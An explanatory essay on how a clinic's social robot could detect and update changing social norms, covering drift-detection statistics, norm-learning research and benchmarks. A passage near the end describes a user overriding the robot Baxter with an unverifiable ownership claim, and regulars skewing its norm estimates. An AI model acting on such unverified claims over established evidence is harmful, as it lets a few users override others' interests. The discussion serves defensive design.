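Raising the threshold by one point delays detection by about 6.5 observations and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. The longer delay is worthwhile when the robot watches many norms. If the clinic monitors 40 entries and sees ten occasions a day for each, a threshold of 4 produces about four false alarms a week. Raising the threshold to 9.4 reduces this to about one a year across all 40 entries, and the robot still flags a real drop to 70% after about 60 observations, or six days.

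Changes in norms that seldom apply take longer to notice. If one visitor with a cough comes in each week, even 26 observations take half a year. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, simulated hospitals that treat 7, 42 or 105 relevant patients a year. In the smallest hospitals, most monitoring charts gave no alarm within the year even though performance had worsened. For the mask entry, asking 400 patients would be quicker than waiting for an alarm.

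To choose the threshold, Hubig and colleagues also simulate many sequences in which nothing changes, record the highest value the sum reaches in each, and pick a value that only a tolerable share of the sequences exceed, such as 5%. A clinic could do the same with sequences that each contain as many greetings as it expects in a year.

How well the test works depends on both the stored rate and the feared rate. If compliance was really 85% all along and the staff stored 90%, the average time to a false alarm at a threshold of 4 drops from 690 observations to about 140. Most small surveys can easily be off by five points, so the staff should check the stored rate against a few weeks of the robot's own counts before switching the alarm on. With a feared rate of 70%, the sum doesn't tend to rise while compliance stays above about 81%, so a slow slide from 90% to 85% will mostly go unnoticed.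 The test also detects only decreases in compliance. To notice that people have started to follow a norm more, such as mask wearing, the clinic has to run a second sum with weights for an increase.

### Comparing the recent past with the older past

A maintainer who can't specify the two rates in advance can use an adaptive window. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes one such method, ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent observations. After each new observation, it compares the averages of the older and newer parts of the window and signals a change if they differ by more than a threshold. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) explains that the window shrinks when there is a change and grows while behaviour is steady. The maintainer therefore doesn't have to decide how many weeks to compare.

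The drawback is that ADWIN detects changes more slowly. Its threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative because it holds for any data within fixed limits. Even for a single comparison with a long, stable past, at a 5% risk of error, ADWIN needs about 46 recent observations to detect a 20-point drop. Repeated checking raises that number.

The more important difference for a norm set is that the cumulative-sum test compares behaviour with the survey, while ADWIN compares it only with earlier behaviour. If the clinic had installed ADWIN in 2023, after people had stopped shaking hands, it would have detected no change and the 2019 entry would have stayed in place. A cumulative-sum test using the 2019 rate would have raised an alarm within days. The clinic could sensibly run ADWIN on entries whose prevalence nobody has measured, and the cumulative-sum test on the others.

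### Recognising a violation on video

These delays hold only if the robot classifies every act correctly. Suppose it mistakes one compliant act in ten for a violation and misses one violation in ten. It will record 18% of acts as violations at 90% compliance, and 34% at 70% compliance. If the staff leave the weights unchanged, the robot will raise a false alarm roughly every 70 observations. If they recalculate the weights from the recorded rates, false alarms become rare again, but the rule-of-thumb delay rises from 26 to 55 observations.

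An error rate of one in ten would be good for current systems that recognize everyday norms, at least on the published tests. *EgoNormia* (2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos filmed from a person's own viewpoint, covering norms such as politeness, privacy and standing distance. The best vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) scored 54%, compared with 92% for people. Those models are well over a year old, and newer ones probably score higher. The questions also require choosing the right action and its justification, which is harder than deciding whether someone stood within a metre. The robot can measure distance with a depth camera alone, so the distance entry is the easiest of the clinic's four to monitor. Phone calls are harder to judge because the robot has to distinguish a call from a voice message, and a patient from a doctor on duty.

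More recent tests are closer to what a robot does. *NormAct* (2026) gives an agent an ordinary goal in a scene where an unstated norm applies, such as queuing, not interrupting, or keeping out of a private room. The agent receives no hint, a hint about the general category of norm, or the exact rule. A developer can compare the three conditions to see whether a system fails because it overlooks the norm or because it can't act on it. *AIRIS* (2026) uses continuous video and checks whether a system's response is based on the right social evidence. It also describes a benchmark called SHREC, which tests whether models can spot a robot's social errors, an ability a robot needs to learn from feedback.

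In *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang et al., 2026), the robot looks for mismatches between an instruction and the situation it finds. If a user sends it into a room with a "Do Not Disturb" sign on the door, it reports the sign to the user. A dated log of these reports and the users' replies would be useful evidence for a maintainer. If users increasingly answer "go in anyway", the entry about closed doors needs review.

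None of this work shows that a system can notice a norm changing. *NormAct*, for example, scores each action against a norm fixed beforehand, so even a perfect score would show only that the system can supply accurate counts.

### An early adopter looks like a violator

When someone breaks a norm, a robot cannot tell from her behaviour that day whether she is being impolite or is a norm entrepreneur, someone who breaks a norm early and whose example others follow. Suppose a visitor answers an outstretched hand with a nod. This is impolite under the stored norm, but if all the other visitors are nodding a year later, she was a norm entrepreneur.

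If the robot treats every nod as bad manners, it will keep offering handshakes long after most people have given them up, and may even help keep the custom going. If it treats the first few nods as a new norm, it will stop offering its hand and slight the majority who still expect a handshake. Most violations don't lead to a new norm, so the robot should treat a single nod as a violation. It is harder to decide when there is enough evidence that the norm has changed.

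Onlookers' reactions are the most direct evidence, because a norm in Malle's sense requires people to demand it of each other. Breaking an obligation or a prohibition invites sanctions, as *Norm violation in online communities* (2020) notes, while doing something merely permitted usually doesn't. If nobody reacts any more when someone refuses a handshake and nods instead, the handshake may have turned from an expectation into an option. If onlookers used to react to one refusal in five and nothing has changed, twenty refusals in a row would pass without a reaction only about 1% of the time. The robot can make this comparison only if it logged reactions while the norm was still stable.

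Simulations support using sanctions in this way. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues gave artificial agents access to every sanction in their group. The agents learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and norms emerged among them. A robot at a reception desk has a harder task because it sees only some of the sanctions, and many are as slight as a raised eyebrow. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024) adds two milder signals, telling and hinting, and reports that agents in a simulated pandemic settled on norms faster when they used these as well as sanctions. In a waiting room, a patient might hint by moving her chair away from someone on the phone.

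A lack of sanctions is still ambiguous, since the Roman distance study suggests that people also leave it to others to correct violations when a norm looks secure. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024), where language models simulated the inhabitants of a small society, conflicts surged early on and nearly vanished once norms had formed. If human communities behave similarly, a burst of arguments about phone calls is a better sign of a change in progress than silence. But the simulated norms included not smoking indoors and being quiet in public, which were presumably in the models' training text, so the simulation may not closely resemble a real change.

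The clearest sign that a norm has changed is disapproval of someone who follows the stored version, as when the robot has stored handshaking as the usual greeting but visitors recoil from an outstretched hand. The robot should therefore record whom each reaction was aimed at, as well as how many reactions there were.

Next, the staff should check how many independent people are deviating. The cumulative-sum test treats every observation as independent evidence, so four relatives who crowd the desk together add 4.4 points in a minute, enough to set off the alarm. Counting each group once, and each person at most once a week, prevents this. Recognising repeat visitors raises privacy problems, but a receptionist can often tell from the appointment list whether an alarm came from thirty patients or from three who attend every day.

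It is hard for a machine that observes alone to tell one person's habits from a community's norm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews methods for identifying norms by observation and describes part of this problem as unsolved, because most of the methods rely on many interacting agents.

The strongest evidence that a norm has changed is that the deviation spreads to more people, but this also takes the longest to observe. If the number of different people who break a rule in four successive weeks is 20, 21, 58 and 22, something unusual probably happened in the third week. If the numbers are 20, 28, 41 and 60, the behaviour is spreading. Changes among regular visitors are especially informative. If 15 regulars switched from handshakes to nods over two months and three switched the other way, chance alone would produce such a lopsided split less than 1% of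 the time.

How long to wait for this evidence depends on how much harm an outdated entry can do. The staff can ask patients about the distance entry as soon as a few unrelated visitors object, because being too cautious there does little harm. They can watch the phone entry for another month.

### When the counts mislead

Behaviour and support for a norm can each change without the other, so an alarm should lead to questions before anyone edits an entry.

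A faulty sensor is the easiest explanation to check. If a cleaner knocks the camera and it then underestimates every distance by 20 cm, the robot will suddenly record more crowding. The shift will begin on a particular day and affect every entry that depends on that camera, while the others stay level. Someone can test for this in a morning by watching 50 visitors at the desk alongside the robot and comparing counts.

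The test can also raise an alarm because the mix of visitors has changed. Suppose that 90% of long-standing patients keep one metre apart but only 60% of the students from a new residence do. When students make up half the visitors, overall compliance is 75%, and the test will usually raise an alarm within 50 observations although nobody has changed their behaviour. The same problem arises in monitoring surgeons' results when they start to treat sicker patients. Cordier and colleagues solve it by calculating an expected risk for each operation from the patient's age, illnesses and other details, so that the sum rises only when results are worse than expected for those patients. A clinic could similarly set separate expected rates for new and long-standing patients, and ask visitors how long they have been coming to tell the two groups apart. If the newcomers are going to stay, however, they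 belong to the community, and the clinic will have to include them in its next survey even though no individual has changed.

Sometimes a rise in violations means that people have begun to treat a situation as a new context. If the clinic starts phoning patients in the waiting room to call them in, they will answer, and the robot will record many violations of the norm against taking calls there. These violations will cluster around appointment times. Asking patients "Would you also take a call from a friend in here?" shows whether the norm still holds for other calls. If it does, the norm set needs an entry for the clinic's calls, and the existing entry can stay as it is.

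Pluralistic ignorance is the hardest case to notice because people who privately reject the norm still follow it. The compliance rate stays at its usual level and triggers no alarm, so only the survey questions about private opinion and about other patients' views can reveal it. A sudden drop in handshakes is likely to last if the most recent survey already found little private support for them.

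The robot has a similar problem with prohibitions. If nobody ever takes a call in the waiting room, it sees neither violations nor sanctions, so it can't tell whether people still object to calls or simply prefer to text. People may also behave differently because the robot is there, in which case a count made while it is switched off will give a different result.

These checks could have worked quickly at the start of the pandemic. In 2019, 65% of the clinic's visitors shook hands. If the check is set to detect a drop to 45%, each refusal adds ln(0.55 / 0.35) = 0.45 to the running total, so nine refusals in a row reach a threshold of 4. In March 2020 that might have taken a single morning. A receptionist would have seen the usual patients refusing at all hours. If asked, many would probably have said that they would shake hands without the virus. That would have been a reason to add a separate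 entry for outbreaks and keep the old handshake entry for later.

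## Updating norms while the robot is in use

With online updating, the robot changes its own norm set from evidence that arrives while it is in use. If an alarm about handshakes had gone off in March 2020, the clinic's staff would still have had to edit the entry themselves, and online updating removes that step. How soon the robot would have stopped offering its hand depends mainly on how much weight it gives each new observation. More weight lets it adapt sooner, but also makes it more likely to drop a norm that still holds and lets fewer visitors teach it a false one.

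### A belief interval for each norm

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, give each norm an interval [α, β] taken from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical framework for combining uncertain evidence. α is the degree of belief in the norm that the evidence directly supports, and β is the highest degree of belief the evidence allows. In the paper's library example, the obligation to be quiet has the interval [0.9, 1], which indicates strong support, while the ban on talking has [0.3, 0.6], which indicates little evidence either way. The centre of the interval estimates how much of the community endorses the norm, and the width shows how much is still unknown.

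Before any evidence arrives, every norm has the interval [0, 1]. The algorithm then processes one source at a time. A source can be a visitor, a member of staff or a sign on the wall, and its verdict on each norm is yes, no or unknown. For each norm N, the algorithm works out how far the observation d supports it:

Bel(N | d) = Bel(N and d) / [Bel(N and d) + Pl(d without N)]

Bel is the belief that the evidence supports, and Pl is the belief that it does not contradict. A clear "yes" rules out every case in which d is true and N is false, so the last term is zero and the result is 1. A clear "no" gives 0. The same formula with Bel and Pl exchanged gives the upper number. The algorithm then mixes the result with what it believed before:

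α_new = p₁ × α_old + p₂ × Bel(N | d)

β_new = p₁ × β_old + p₂ × Pl(N | d)

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, so p₂ is the share of the new belief that comes from the latest observation. Suppose p₂ is 0.05 and the clinic's robot starts with no information about whether people expect handshakes. A first visitor who says yes moves the interval from [0, 1] to [0.05, 1]. A second who says no moves it to about [0.05, 0.95], and a third who says yes moves it to about [0.10, 0.95].

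When observations are clear, each one multiplies the width of the interval by p₁, whatever the answer was. The width therefore depends only on how many observations the robot has processed, and disagreement among visitors does not widen it. If a community abruptly drops a norm that the robot knows well, the interval moves from the top of the scale to the bottom while staying narrow. A maintainer who takes a narrow interval to mean that the norm is settled would be wrong during such a change.

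### The library and the boardroom

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated agents that moved from a library into a boardroom. The agents used participants' answers in the detection task to learn which actions, such as reading, talking and walking, people permit in each room. One agent always knew which room it was in, while the other was unsure near the doorway and attributed what it observed there partly to each room.

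| Action and room | People who said it is permitted | Agent sure of the room | Agent unsure at the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Talking, boardroom | 100% | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Walking, library | 91% | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Walking, boardroom | 32% | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |

All four intervals of the agent that was sure of its room contain the true rate. None of the other agent's do, because talk from the boardroom made talking look more acceptable in the library, and library behaviour likewise distorted the boardroom entries. Its intervals are also narrower, even though it had worse information, because it counted the observations at the doorway towards both rooms.

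The algorithm handled missing evidence better. The agent with information about its room had no data on using computers in the boardroom, so the algorithm correctly left that entry at [0, 1].

Sarathy and colleagues' results do not support their claim that the remaining uncertainty reflects people's imperfect agreement. For the agent that was sure which room it was in, the interval for reading in the library, which everyone permitted, was just as wide as the interval for talking there, on which people were almost evenly split. Each result also comes from a single run.

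The main limitation for someone who maintains a norm set is that the "changing contexts" in the title are different rooms. The agents moved between the library and the boardroom, but each room's norms stayed the same throughout. The test shows that the algorithm can keep the norms of two rooms separate when it recognises the rooms, but not how it responds when a community changes the norms of one room. The update formula implies that it would eventually follow such a change, at a speed set by p₂.

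### How quickly old evidence should fade

Sarathy and colleagues do not report which weights they used, so a maintainer has to choose them. If every observation is a clear 0 or 1, the centre of the interval is soon close to a running average in which older observations count less and less. After n observations, a share of (1 − p₂)ⁿ of the old belief is left. The running average also wobbles from chance, with a standard deviation of

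√(p(1 − p) × p₂ / (2 − p₂))

where p is the true endorsement rate. The table compares two weights with a plain average, in which 1,000 earlier observations all count equally. The standard deviations are for 50% endorsement.

| Method | Observations to absorb half of a sudden change | Standard deviation | Time at ten observations a day | Time at one a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₂ = 0.05 | 14 | 0.08 | A day and a half | 14 weeks |
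| p₂ = 0.01 | 69 | 0.035 | One week | 16 months |
| Plain average | 1,000 | 0.016 | 100 days | 19 years |

Suppose endorsement of a norm falls overnight from 90% to 10%. With p₂ = 0.05, the robot's estimate drops below 50% after about 14 observations. A plain average takes as many new observations as it already has to fall to 50%. For example, 900 endorsements out of 1,000 become 1,000 out of 2,000 after another 1,000 observations. A robot that learns by plain averaging therefore adapts more slowly the longer it has been in use.

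A robot that learns fast sometimes acts on noise. Suppose the true endorsement of the mask entry stays at 55% and the robot drops any norm whose estimate is below 50%. With p₂ = 0.05, the estimate would be below the cutoff about a quarter of the time, so the robot would keep dropping and restoring the norm. With p₂ = 0.01, the estimate would be below the cutoff only about 8% of the time. The distance entry has 90% endorsement, so the robot would almost never drop it by mistake, even with p₂ = 0.05.

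One weight for the whole norm set is therefore a poor choice. Greetings happen all day, so the clinic can give them a small weight and still follow a change within weeks. With p₂ = 0.005, the running estimate would be as precise as a random survey of about 400 people, and it would still reflect half of a sudden change after 139 observations, or two weeks. Visitors with a cough are rare, so no weight makes the mask entry both quick to update and reliable. The algorithm sets its weights separately for each norm and each observation, so the clinic could also keep a small weight in ordinary times and raise it temporarily after an alarm.

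The comparison with a survey holds only if the observations measure the same thing as the survey question. Sarathy and colleagues let the robot count a person who is quiet in a library as endorsing quiet. But behaviour and endorsement can diverge while a norm is changing. Observed behaviour therefore belongs in the prevalence column of the clinic's table, and only answers and reactions should change endorsement. The algorithm also does not estimate deontic force. An interval near [1, 1] means that nearly everyone endorses the norm, but it does not show whether they would frown at a violation or file a complaint.

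### What other designs can revise

The Norm Learning Game, which Malle and colleagues planned as training before deployment, covers more parts of an entry than the other designs. Players' corrections can add missing norms and change the contexts and forces of existing ones. A clinic could play the game again each year with a few patients and a copy of the robot's current norm set. But Malle and colleagues had not tested their whole scheme as of 2020, and the game, unlike silent observation, takes up volunteers' time.

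A robot can also ask questions while it works. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) drove the humanoid robot Pepper by hand through ten places on a university campus, two each of five kinds, such as libraries and kitchens. At each place, Pepper guessed the kind of room from its camera, and the experimenter typed in the right answer. Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to do things there, such as walk or talk loudly. The limit of three was arbitrary, chosen to avoid annoying people, and the questions took about ten seconds in all.

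Pepper stores the answers as belief intervals like those of Sarathy and colleagues, but it starts from the first answer instead of from ignorance. One "no" sets an entry to [0, 0], which means complete certainty. When the experimenter said that talking quietly was not allowed in one library and then that it was allowed in another, the interval moved only to [0, 0.5]. The result was still closer to the older answer, which is a mistake if the norm has changed. However, the answers concerned different libraries, so perhaps neither was out of date. Ayub and Wagner left making the robot act on what it had learned for later work.

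Learning from corrections can also change the conditions of a rule. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) taught the industrial robot Baxter which objects it may pick up, collect or throw away. When someone stops it with "No Baxter, that's mine!", it learns that the object is off limits, that it belongs to the speaker, and that there is a rule against throwing away the speaker's things. From several such examples, it can also induce a rule that nobody has stated. In simulations with 20 blocks and three owners, the researchers told the system what was allowed for half of the blocks. The rules it induced predicted 94.5% of permissions correctly, compared with 58% for assuming that everything was allowed. When ownership was also uncertain, accuracy fell to 84%.

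Other norms keep their wording while the numbers behind it change. "Keep a polite distance" meant one metre in 2019 and nearly two in 2020. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) presents a control system for robots that can revise what such words mean. Its rules have the form "if the situation is sociable, keep a medium distance", and it defines "medium" by a curve that gives each distance a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Once the robot has gathered a set number of observations for a type of situation, it moves the centre of the curve to the average observed distance and adjusts the width to match the spread.

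In simulation, the system learned the distances, voice volumes and gestures of two invented societies from 10 or 40 observations per type of situation. It still worked when the simulation mislabelled a fifth of the situations. In one of the societies, people stood 92 cm apart on average, with a spread of 30 cm. With that much spread, an average of 10 observations is typically off by about 9 cm, and an average of 40 by about 5 cm. It would be better for the clinic to wait for 40 observations, because standing 10 cm too close already makes people uncomfortable. The simulated robot discards old data, so its learned values keep shifting slightly.

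Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad placed their robot in an unfamiliar society whose norms then did not change. Because the adaptation uses only recent data, it should also follow changing norms, but they did not simulate this. The mechanism does not change the rules themselves, or any prohibitions or obligations. In April 2020, it could have increased the clinic robot's distance from people from one metre to almost two, but the robot would have kept offering to shake hands.

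Entire rules can come and go in Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*. Their simulated agents live in a small world where they pick apples, keep a river clean and respect each other's territory. A newcomer starts with a list of 68 possible rules and gives each a low probability. It assumes that the others pursue their own interests within shared rules, so an agent that walks past ripe apples on a neighbour's land is evidence of a rule against taking them. After each step, the newcomer updates every rule ν separately:

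P_new(ν) ∝ P(observed actions | ν) × P_old(ν)

Newcomers learned most of the five rules in force within 300 steps, while trial-and-error methods need millions. By the end, the newcomers had learned 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules they believed in were real. One false rule forbade moving when more than 55% of the river was dirty. The river never got that dirty because the others kept cleaning it, and the newcomer mistook a situation that never arose for one that the others avoided. A robot in a clinic where nobody has ever brought a dog could similarly conclude that dogs are forbidden.

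The update also has no built-in way to discount old evidence. Suppose a robot is judging whether visitors are supposed to shake hands, and it expects 90% to do so if the norm exists and 50% if it doesn't. If it has seen 1,000 greetings at 90% and the rate then falls to 50%, it needs about 720 more greetings before the two possibilities are equally likely. A cumulative-sum test avoids this problem by not letting its sum fall below zero, and a cap on the accumulated evidence would avoid it here. In the simulation, old beliefs disappear because agents die and newcomers replace them.

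| Design | A change at the clinic it could make | A change it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Norm Learning Game | Lower the force of the handshake entry | Fewer people follow a rule that they still profess |
| Belief intervals | Lower the endorsement of handshakes | Visitors bump elbows, which is not on the list of actions |
| Pepper's questions | Add a new room and what the robot may do there | People still permit a handshake but no longer expect one |
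| Baxter's rules | Add an exception for one group of visitors | People mind a violation less than before |
| SONAR | Increase the standing distance | Handshakes become unacceptable |
| Bayesian rule induction | Drop the rule on phone calls | A new rule that nobody put on the list |

Of these designs, only the game revises how strong a norm is. A clinic that combined them all would still need to ask people how much they mind violations of each norm.

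### A norm that reverses in simulation

Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, caused a norm to change partway through an experiment. Simulated cars arrive at a crossing without traffic lights and have to learn who gives way. Each car keeps one running value for going and another for stopping. It updates them with the same kind of formula that Sarathy and colleagues use, giving the latest outcome a weight of 0.2. The penalty for waiting grows with the length of the wait, up to the penalty for a collision. Departing cars pass on what they have learned to newcomers travelling in the same direction.

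When traffic was equal in both directions, the north–south cars gained priority in 508 of 1,000 runs and the east–west cars in the other 492. Either norm works, and which one forms is a matter of chance. With 30% more traffic from north to south, the busier direction gained priority, and the norm settled after about 25,000 time steps. The researchers reversed the traffic at step 44,000, and the norm had reversed too by about step 50,000. Adapting therefore took roughly 6,000 steps, about a quarter of the time needed to form the first norm. Mashayekhi and colleagues attribute the faster change to the agents already having a notion of norms.

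With a weight of 0.2, a car adjusts halfway to a change in its payoffs in about three encounters, so the weight alone cannot explain why the reversal took thousands of steps. One likely reason is that the cars rarely experiment by then. The chance that a car tries an action at random falls quickly as it meets the same situation again, and a car that always stops learns little about what would happen if it went. Another likely reason is that going gives a better payoff only after the cars on the other road have begun to stop.

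The result is encouraging because the group was able to abandon an established norm. But the numbers do not apply to a clinic. In the simulation, every car ran a copy of the same learning program and was assumed to share its experience truthfully. The norm followed directly from what was efficient, and no car met disapproval for giving way under the old rule. A robot in a waiting room is one learner among people, who change their norms for reasons it cannot calculate from queue lengths.

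### Language models as newcomers

A robot that runs on a large language model could in principle work out a new norm by watching, and describe it in words instead of choosing from a list. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability. A newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or cinema where five to nine other agents already live under a hidden norm. The researchers wrote 50 norms, covering which door to use, when to move, how to queue, or who may take which seat. They made the norms arbitrary so that a model could not succeed by recalling familiar manners. At least one of the other agents breaks the norm while the newcomer is learning. When anyone breaks it, a red cross appears on that agent for one step, visible to all.

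The newcomer has 200 steps in which to learn the norm. At each step it acts, observes the others, and writes down its current guess at the norm. The researchers then freeze its final statement and test the newcomer in new situations, where it has to complete a task without any violations.

| Participant | Task completed without a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
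| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm in advance | 90.7% |
| Best human performance per norm | 88.0% |

The models' main difficulty is discovering the norm, since GPT-5.6 Sol follows it well once someone states it. Norm compliance aside, Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of the tasks. The human figure shows that the norms are learnable, but it overstates how well people did on average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a selection of 25, so about four people attempted each norm, and the figure uses only the best of them.

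The most useful finding for a robot is that the models' statements of a norm improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after they saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed it had to keep a minimum distance from agents of other groups. It saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without any sanction, but kept the belief until it was sanctioned itself. The human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes. A robot that learns like these models would have to offend a patient before learning a norm it could have learned by watching visitors.

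Additional training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same kind. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7% at best, but it still barely used other agents' behaviour.

The hidden norm stays the same throughout each episode, and Li and colleagues leave changing norms to future work. Two details of the study suggest that a changing norm would cause problems. The stronger models improved rapidly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although they were still breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. A learner that stops revising while it is still wrong will probably also be slow to revise a belief that used to be right. The test also gives each model the last ten steps and a permanent record of all its violations. If the norm changed halfway, that record would contain sanctions for behaviour that had since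 become acceptable. A robot with such a memory needs a date on every sanction and a rule for when old ones stop counting.

The researchers could easily build a suitable test from these parts by swapping the norm at step 100 without notice and counting how many violations a model commits before it follows the new one. They would also need runs in which the norm stays the same but a few background agents violate it, to see whether the model abandons it too.

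### Forgetting norms that still hold

Any method that lets old evidence fade can lose a valid norm. If the clinic's visitors avoid handshakes for two weeks during a flu outbreak, the robot sees about 100 greetings. With p₂ = 0.05, less than 1% of its earlier evidence about ordinary greetings remains, and with p₂ = 0.01, only 37% remains. The robot will relearn the norm afterwards if it sees enough handshakes between people, but until then it will be cold toward patients who expect one.

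In one experiment, Oldenburg and Tan gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each agent that died with a newcomer that knew none of the rules. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations, such as cleaning the river, died out even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to only one role, so a newcomer often had only one agent to learn from. The agents also reconsidered every ten steps which uncertain rules to follow, so they tended to abandon long tasks halfway, which made the obligations harder for others to recognise. In a clinic, the norms most at risk are likewise those that few people have occasion to follow, such as what a visitor does when a patient faints.

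People can also fail to follow a norm because it is difficult. One rule in the simulation obliged farmers to pay the agents who cleaned for them, but a farmer first had to catch up with the cleaner. Newcomers who watched the farmers fail gave the rule a probability of only 0.4 after 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan conclude that better learners should distinguish a norm that people cannot fulfil from one that does not exist. If the mask dispenser at the clinic's entrance is empty, visitors with a cough will go without, and the robot should not count them as evidence against the mask norm. Nor can anyone keep one metre away in a crowded waiting room. The simplest protection is for the robot to record whether people could comply and to ignore occasions when they could not.

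A robot can forget a context as well as a norm. Neural networks that learn new categories tend to overwrite old ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. If the clinic's robot learns to recognise a new consulting room but forgets the waiting room, it can no longer apply the waiting-room norms, even though they are still in its norm set. Ayub and Wagner counter this by storing a statistical summary of each kind of room and generating artificial examples of the old kinds whenever Pepper learns a new one. Pepper then recognised four of the five places that belonged to kinds it had already visited. With so few trials, the true rate could be much lower or higher.

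For rare norms, the clinic can let the running estimate mark an entry inactive but never delete it.

### Exceptions that hide a change

When new evidence contradicts a rule, a learner can revise the rule or add an exception to it. Baxter's algorithm mostly adds exceptions. If someone allows an action that a rule forbids, the algorithm looks for extra conditions that cover the permitted case and as few forbidden ones as possible, then makes an exception for cases that meet those conditions. This works well if Blake lets the robot tidy away one particular pencil, but badly if Blake no longer minds at all, because the algorithm then narrows the rule one exception at a time.

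Suppose the clinic's patients stop caring about phone calls in the waiting room. The first person to object when the robot asks them to take a call outside is sitting by the window, the second comes in the early morning, and the third is wearing a red coat. After a month the robot has exceptions for windows, mornings and red coats, and still sends everyone else outside. Each exception fits the case it came from. But if the robot checks 20 irrelevant features at the 5% level, on average one will look relevant by chance. The robot should therefore keep an exception only if that exception also predicts how the next few dozen people react.

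The threshold for learning new rules can also keep a robot from detecting a change. Tan and colleagues' system induces new rules only when more than 10% of the instructions it has received conflict with its current rules. Below that, it keeps its rules and uses them to reinterpret the facts. For example, if someone forbids it to throw away an object it had classed as unowned, it infers that the object probably has an owner. This is sensible for stable norms, but if only one instruction in twenty at the clinic concerns handshakes, a complete reversal of the handshake norm would put just 5% of the instructions in conflict and never reach the threshold. To detect the reversal, the system would need a separate threshold for each norm.

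The opposite error is to average two contexts that should be separate, as happened with Pepper's libraries and at the boardroom door. The clinic can compare groups over time to see whether a norm now differs between them or has changed for everyone. Suppose 60% of people used to refrain from phone calls in the waiting room, whatever they were there for. If only 10% of those waiting for urgent news now refrain, while the rest still do so at 60%, the entry needs a second context. If both groups have fallen to 30%, the norm has weakened. This comparison is possible only if the robot recorded why people were waiting before anyone knew it would matter, which is a reason to log more about each occasion than the current entries use.

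An exception to a norm is the right choice when the new condition can end and the robot has some way to learn that it has ended. A rule against handshakes during an outbreak is one example.

### A few users steering the robot

All of these designs accept evidence from anyone. With p₂ = 0.05, ten refusals in a row lower an entry's endorsement from 80% to below 50%, and one determined visitor can supply them in an afternoon. With p₂ = 0.01, the same drop takes 47 refusals in a row.

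Giving each response a smaller weight only slows the influence of a visitor who responds often. Suppose the robot greets ten people a day. Four are regulars who come every weekday and always refuse a handshake. The other six are different people each day, and 80% of them want one. The robot's running estimate of support for handshakes settles at around 48% whatever the weight. But the regulars are only four of the week's 34 visitors, and counting each person once would put support at 71%. The regulars can skew the estimate without meaning to, because the robot greets them more often. So can the receptionist, who works beside the robot all day.

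Sarathy and colleagues' data format includes a reliability weight for every source, which a clinic could use to correct for repeat visitors. In their test, all sources had the same weight. If the clinic can recognise repeat visitors, it could give each of five daily observations of the same person a fifth of the usual weight, so that each person again counts once per week.

Direct instructions are easier to abuse than observations. In a demonstration with Baxter, a second user told the robot to throw away an object that it had classed as the first user's. It refused and apologised. The second user then claimed that the object was his alone, and the robot threw it away. It could not check the claim, yet gave it more weight than everything it had learned from the first user. Pepper has a similar weakness, because a single answer makes it completely certain. Ayub and Wagner state that they assume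 answers are correct and that wrong ones would harm the result.

Asking several people makes it much harder for a small group to steer the robot's norms. If the clinic's robot asked five different visitors, drawn at random from the week's list of 34, the chance that most of them would be among the four regulars is less than 1%. If it asked only whoever was at the desk, it would reach one of the regulars 40% of the time. The robot can use the quick answer to decide how to treat the person in front of it, for example by not offering her a hand again, and wait for all five answers before changing how it treats everyone else.

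The clinic can also limit how far the robot may move an entry on its own. If the limit is 0.1 from the last surveyed force, a group of regulars can make the robot skip handshakes when there is a queue, because efficiency takes priority at a force of 0.3, but they cannot make it treat a handshake as an offence. The same limit would have kept the robot offering handshakes in March 2020, so staff would still have to decide on large, sudden changes.

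## When the robot keeps an old norm alive or creates a new one

A robot may influence its visitors' behavior, just as they can influence its norm set. The clinic's robot offers its hand to everyone who comes to the desk, all day, in view of the waiting room. If this makes people more likely to shake hands with each other, the robot is changing the norm that its counts and the clinic's surveys are meant to measure. Entrenchment occurs when a robot prolongs a norm that the community would otherwise have dropped.

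### The argument that robots entrench norms

Suppose most of the clinic's patients would now rather nod, but each assumes that the others still expect a handshake (pluralistic ignorance). A patient arrives and the robot holds out its hand. She doesn't know that the staff last asked patients about greetings in 2019, so she takes the gesture as a sign that patients here want handshakes, and shakes its hand. The people waiting see this and draw the same conclusion.

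Critics of norm-following robots argue that when a robot consistently follows a fading norm, the norm looks more stable than it is. People who dislike the norm feel more alone than they are, and are less likely to object or to be the first to stop. The robot's behaviour is also false evidence of support, since a robot that follows a handshake norm, for example, keeps offering handshakes whether or not anybody wants them.

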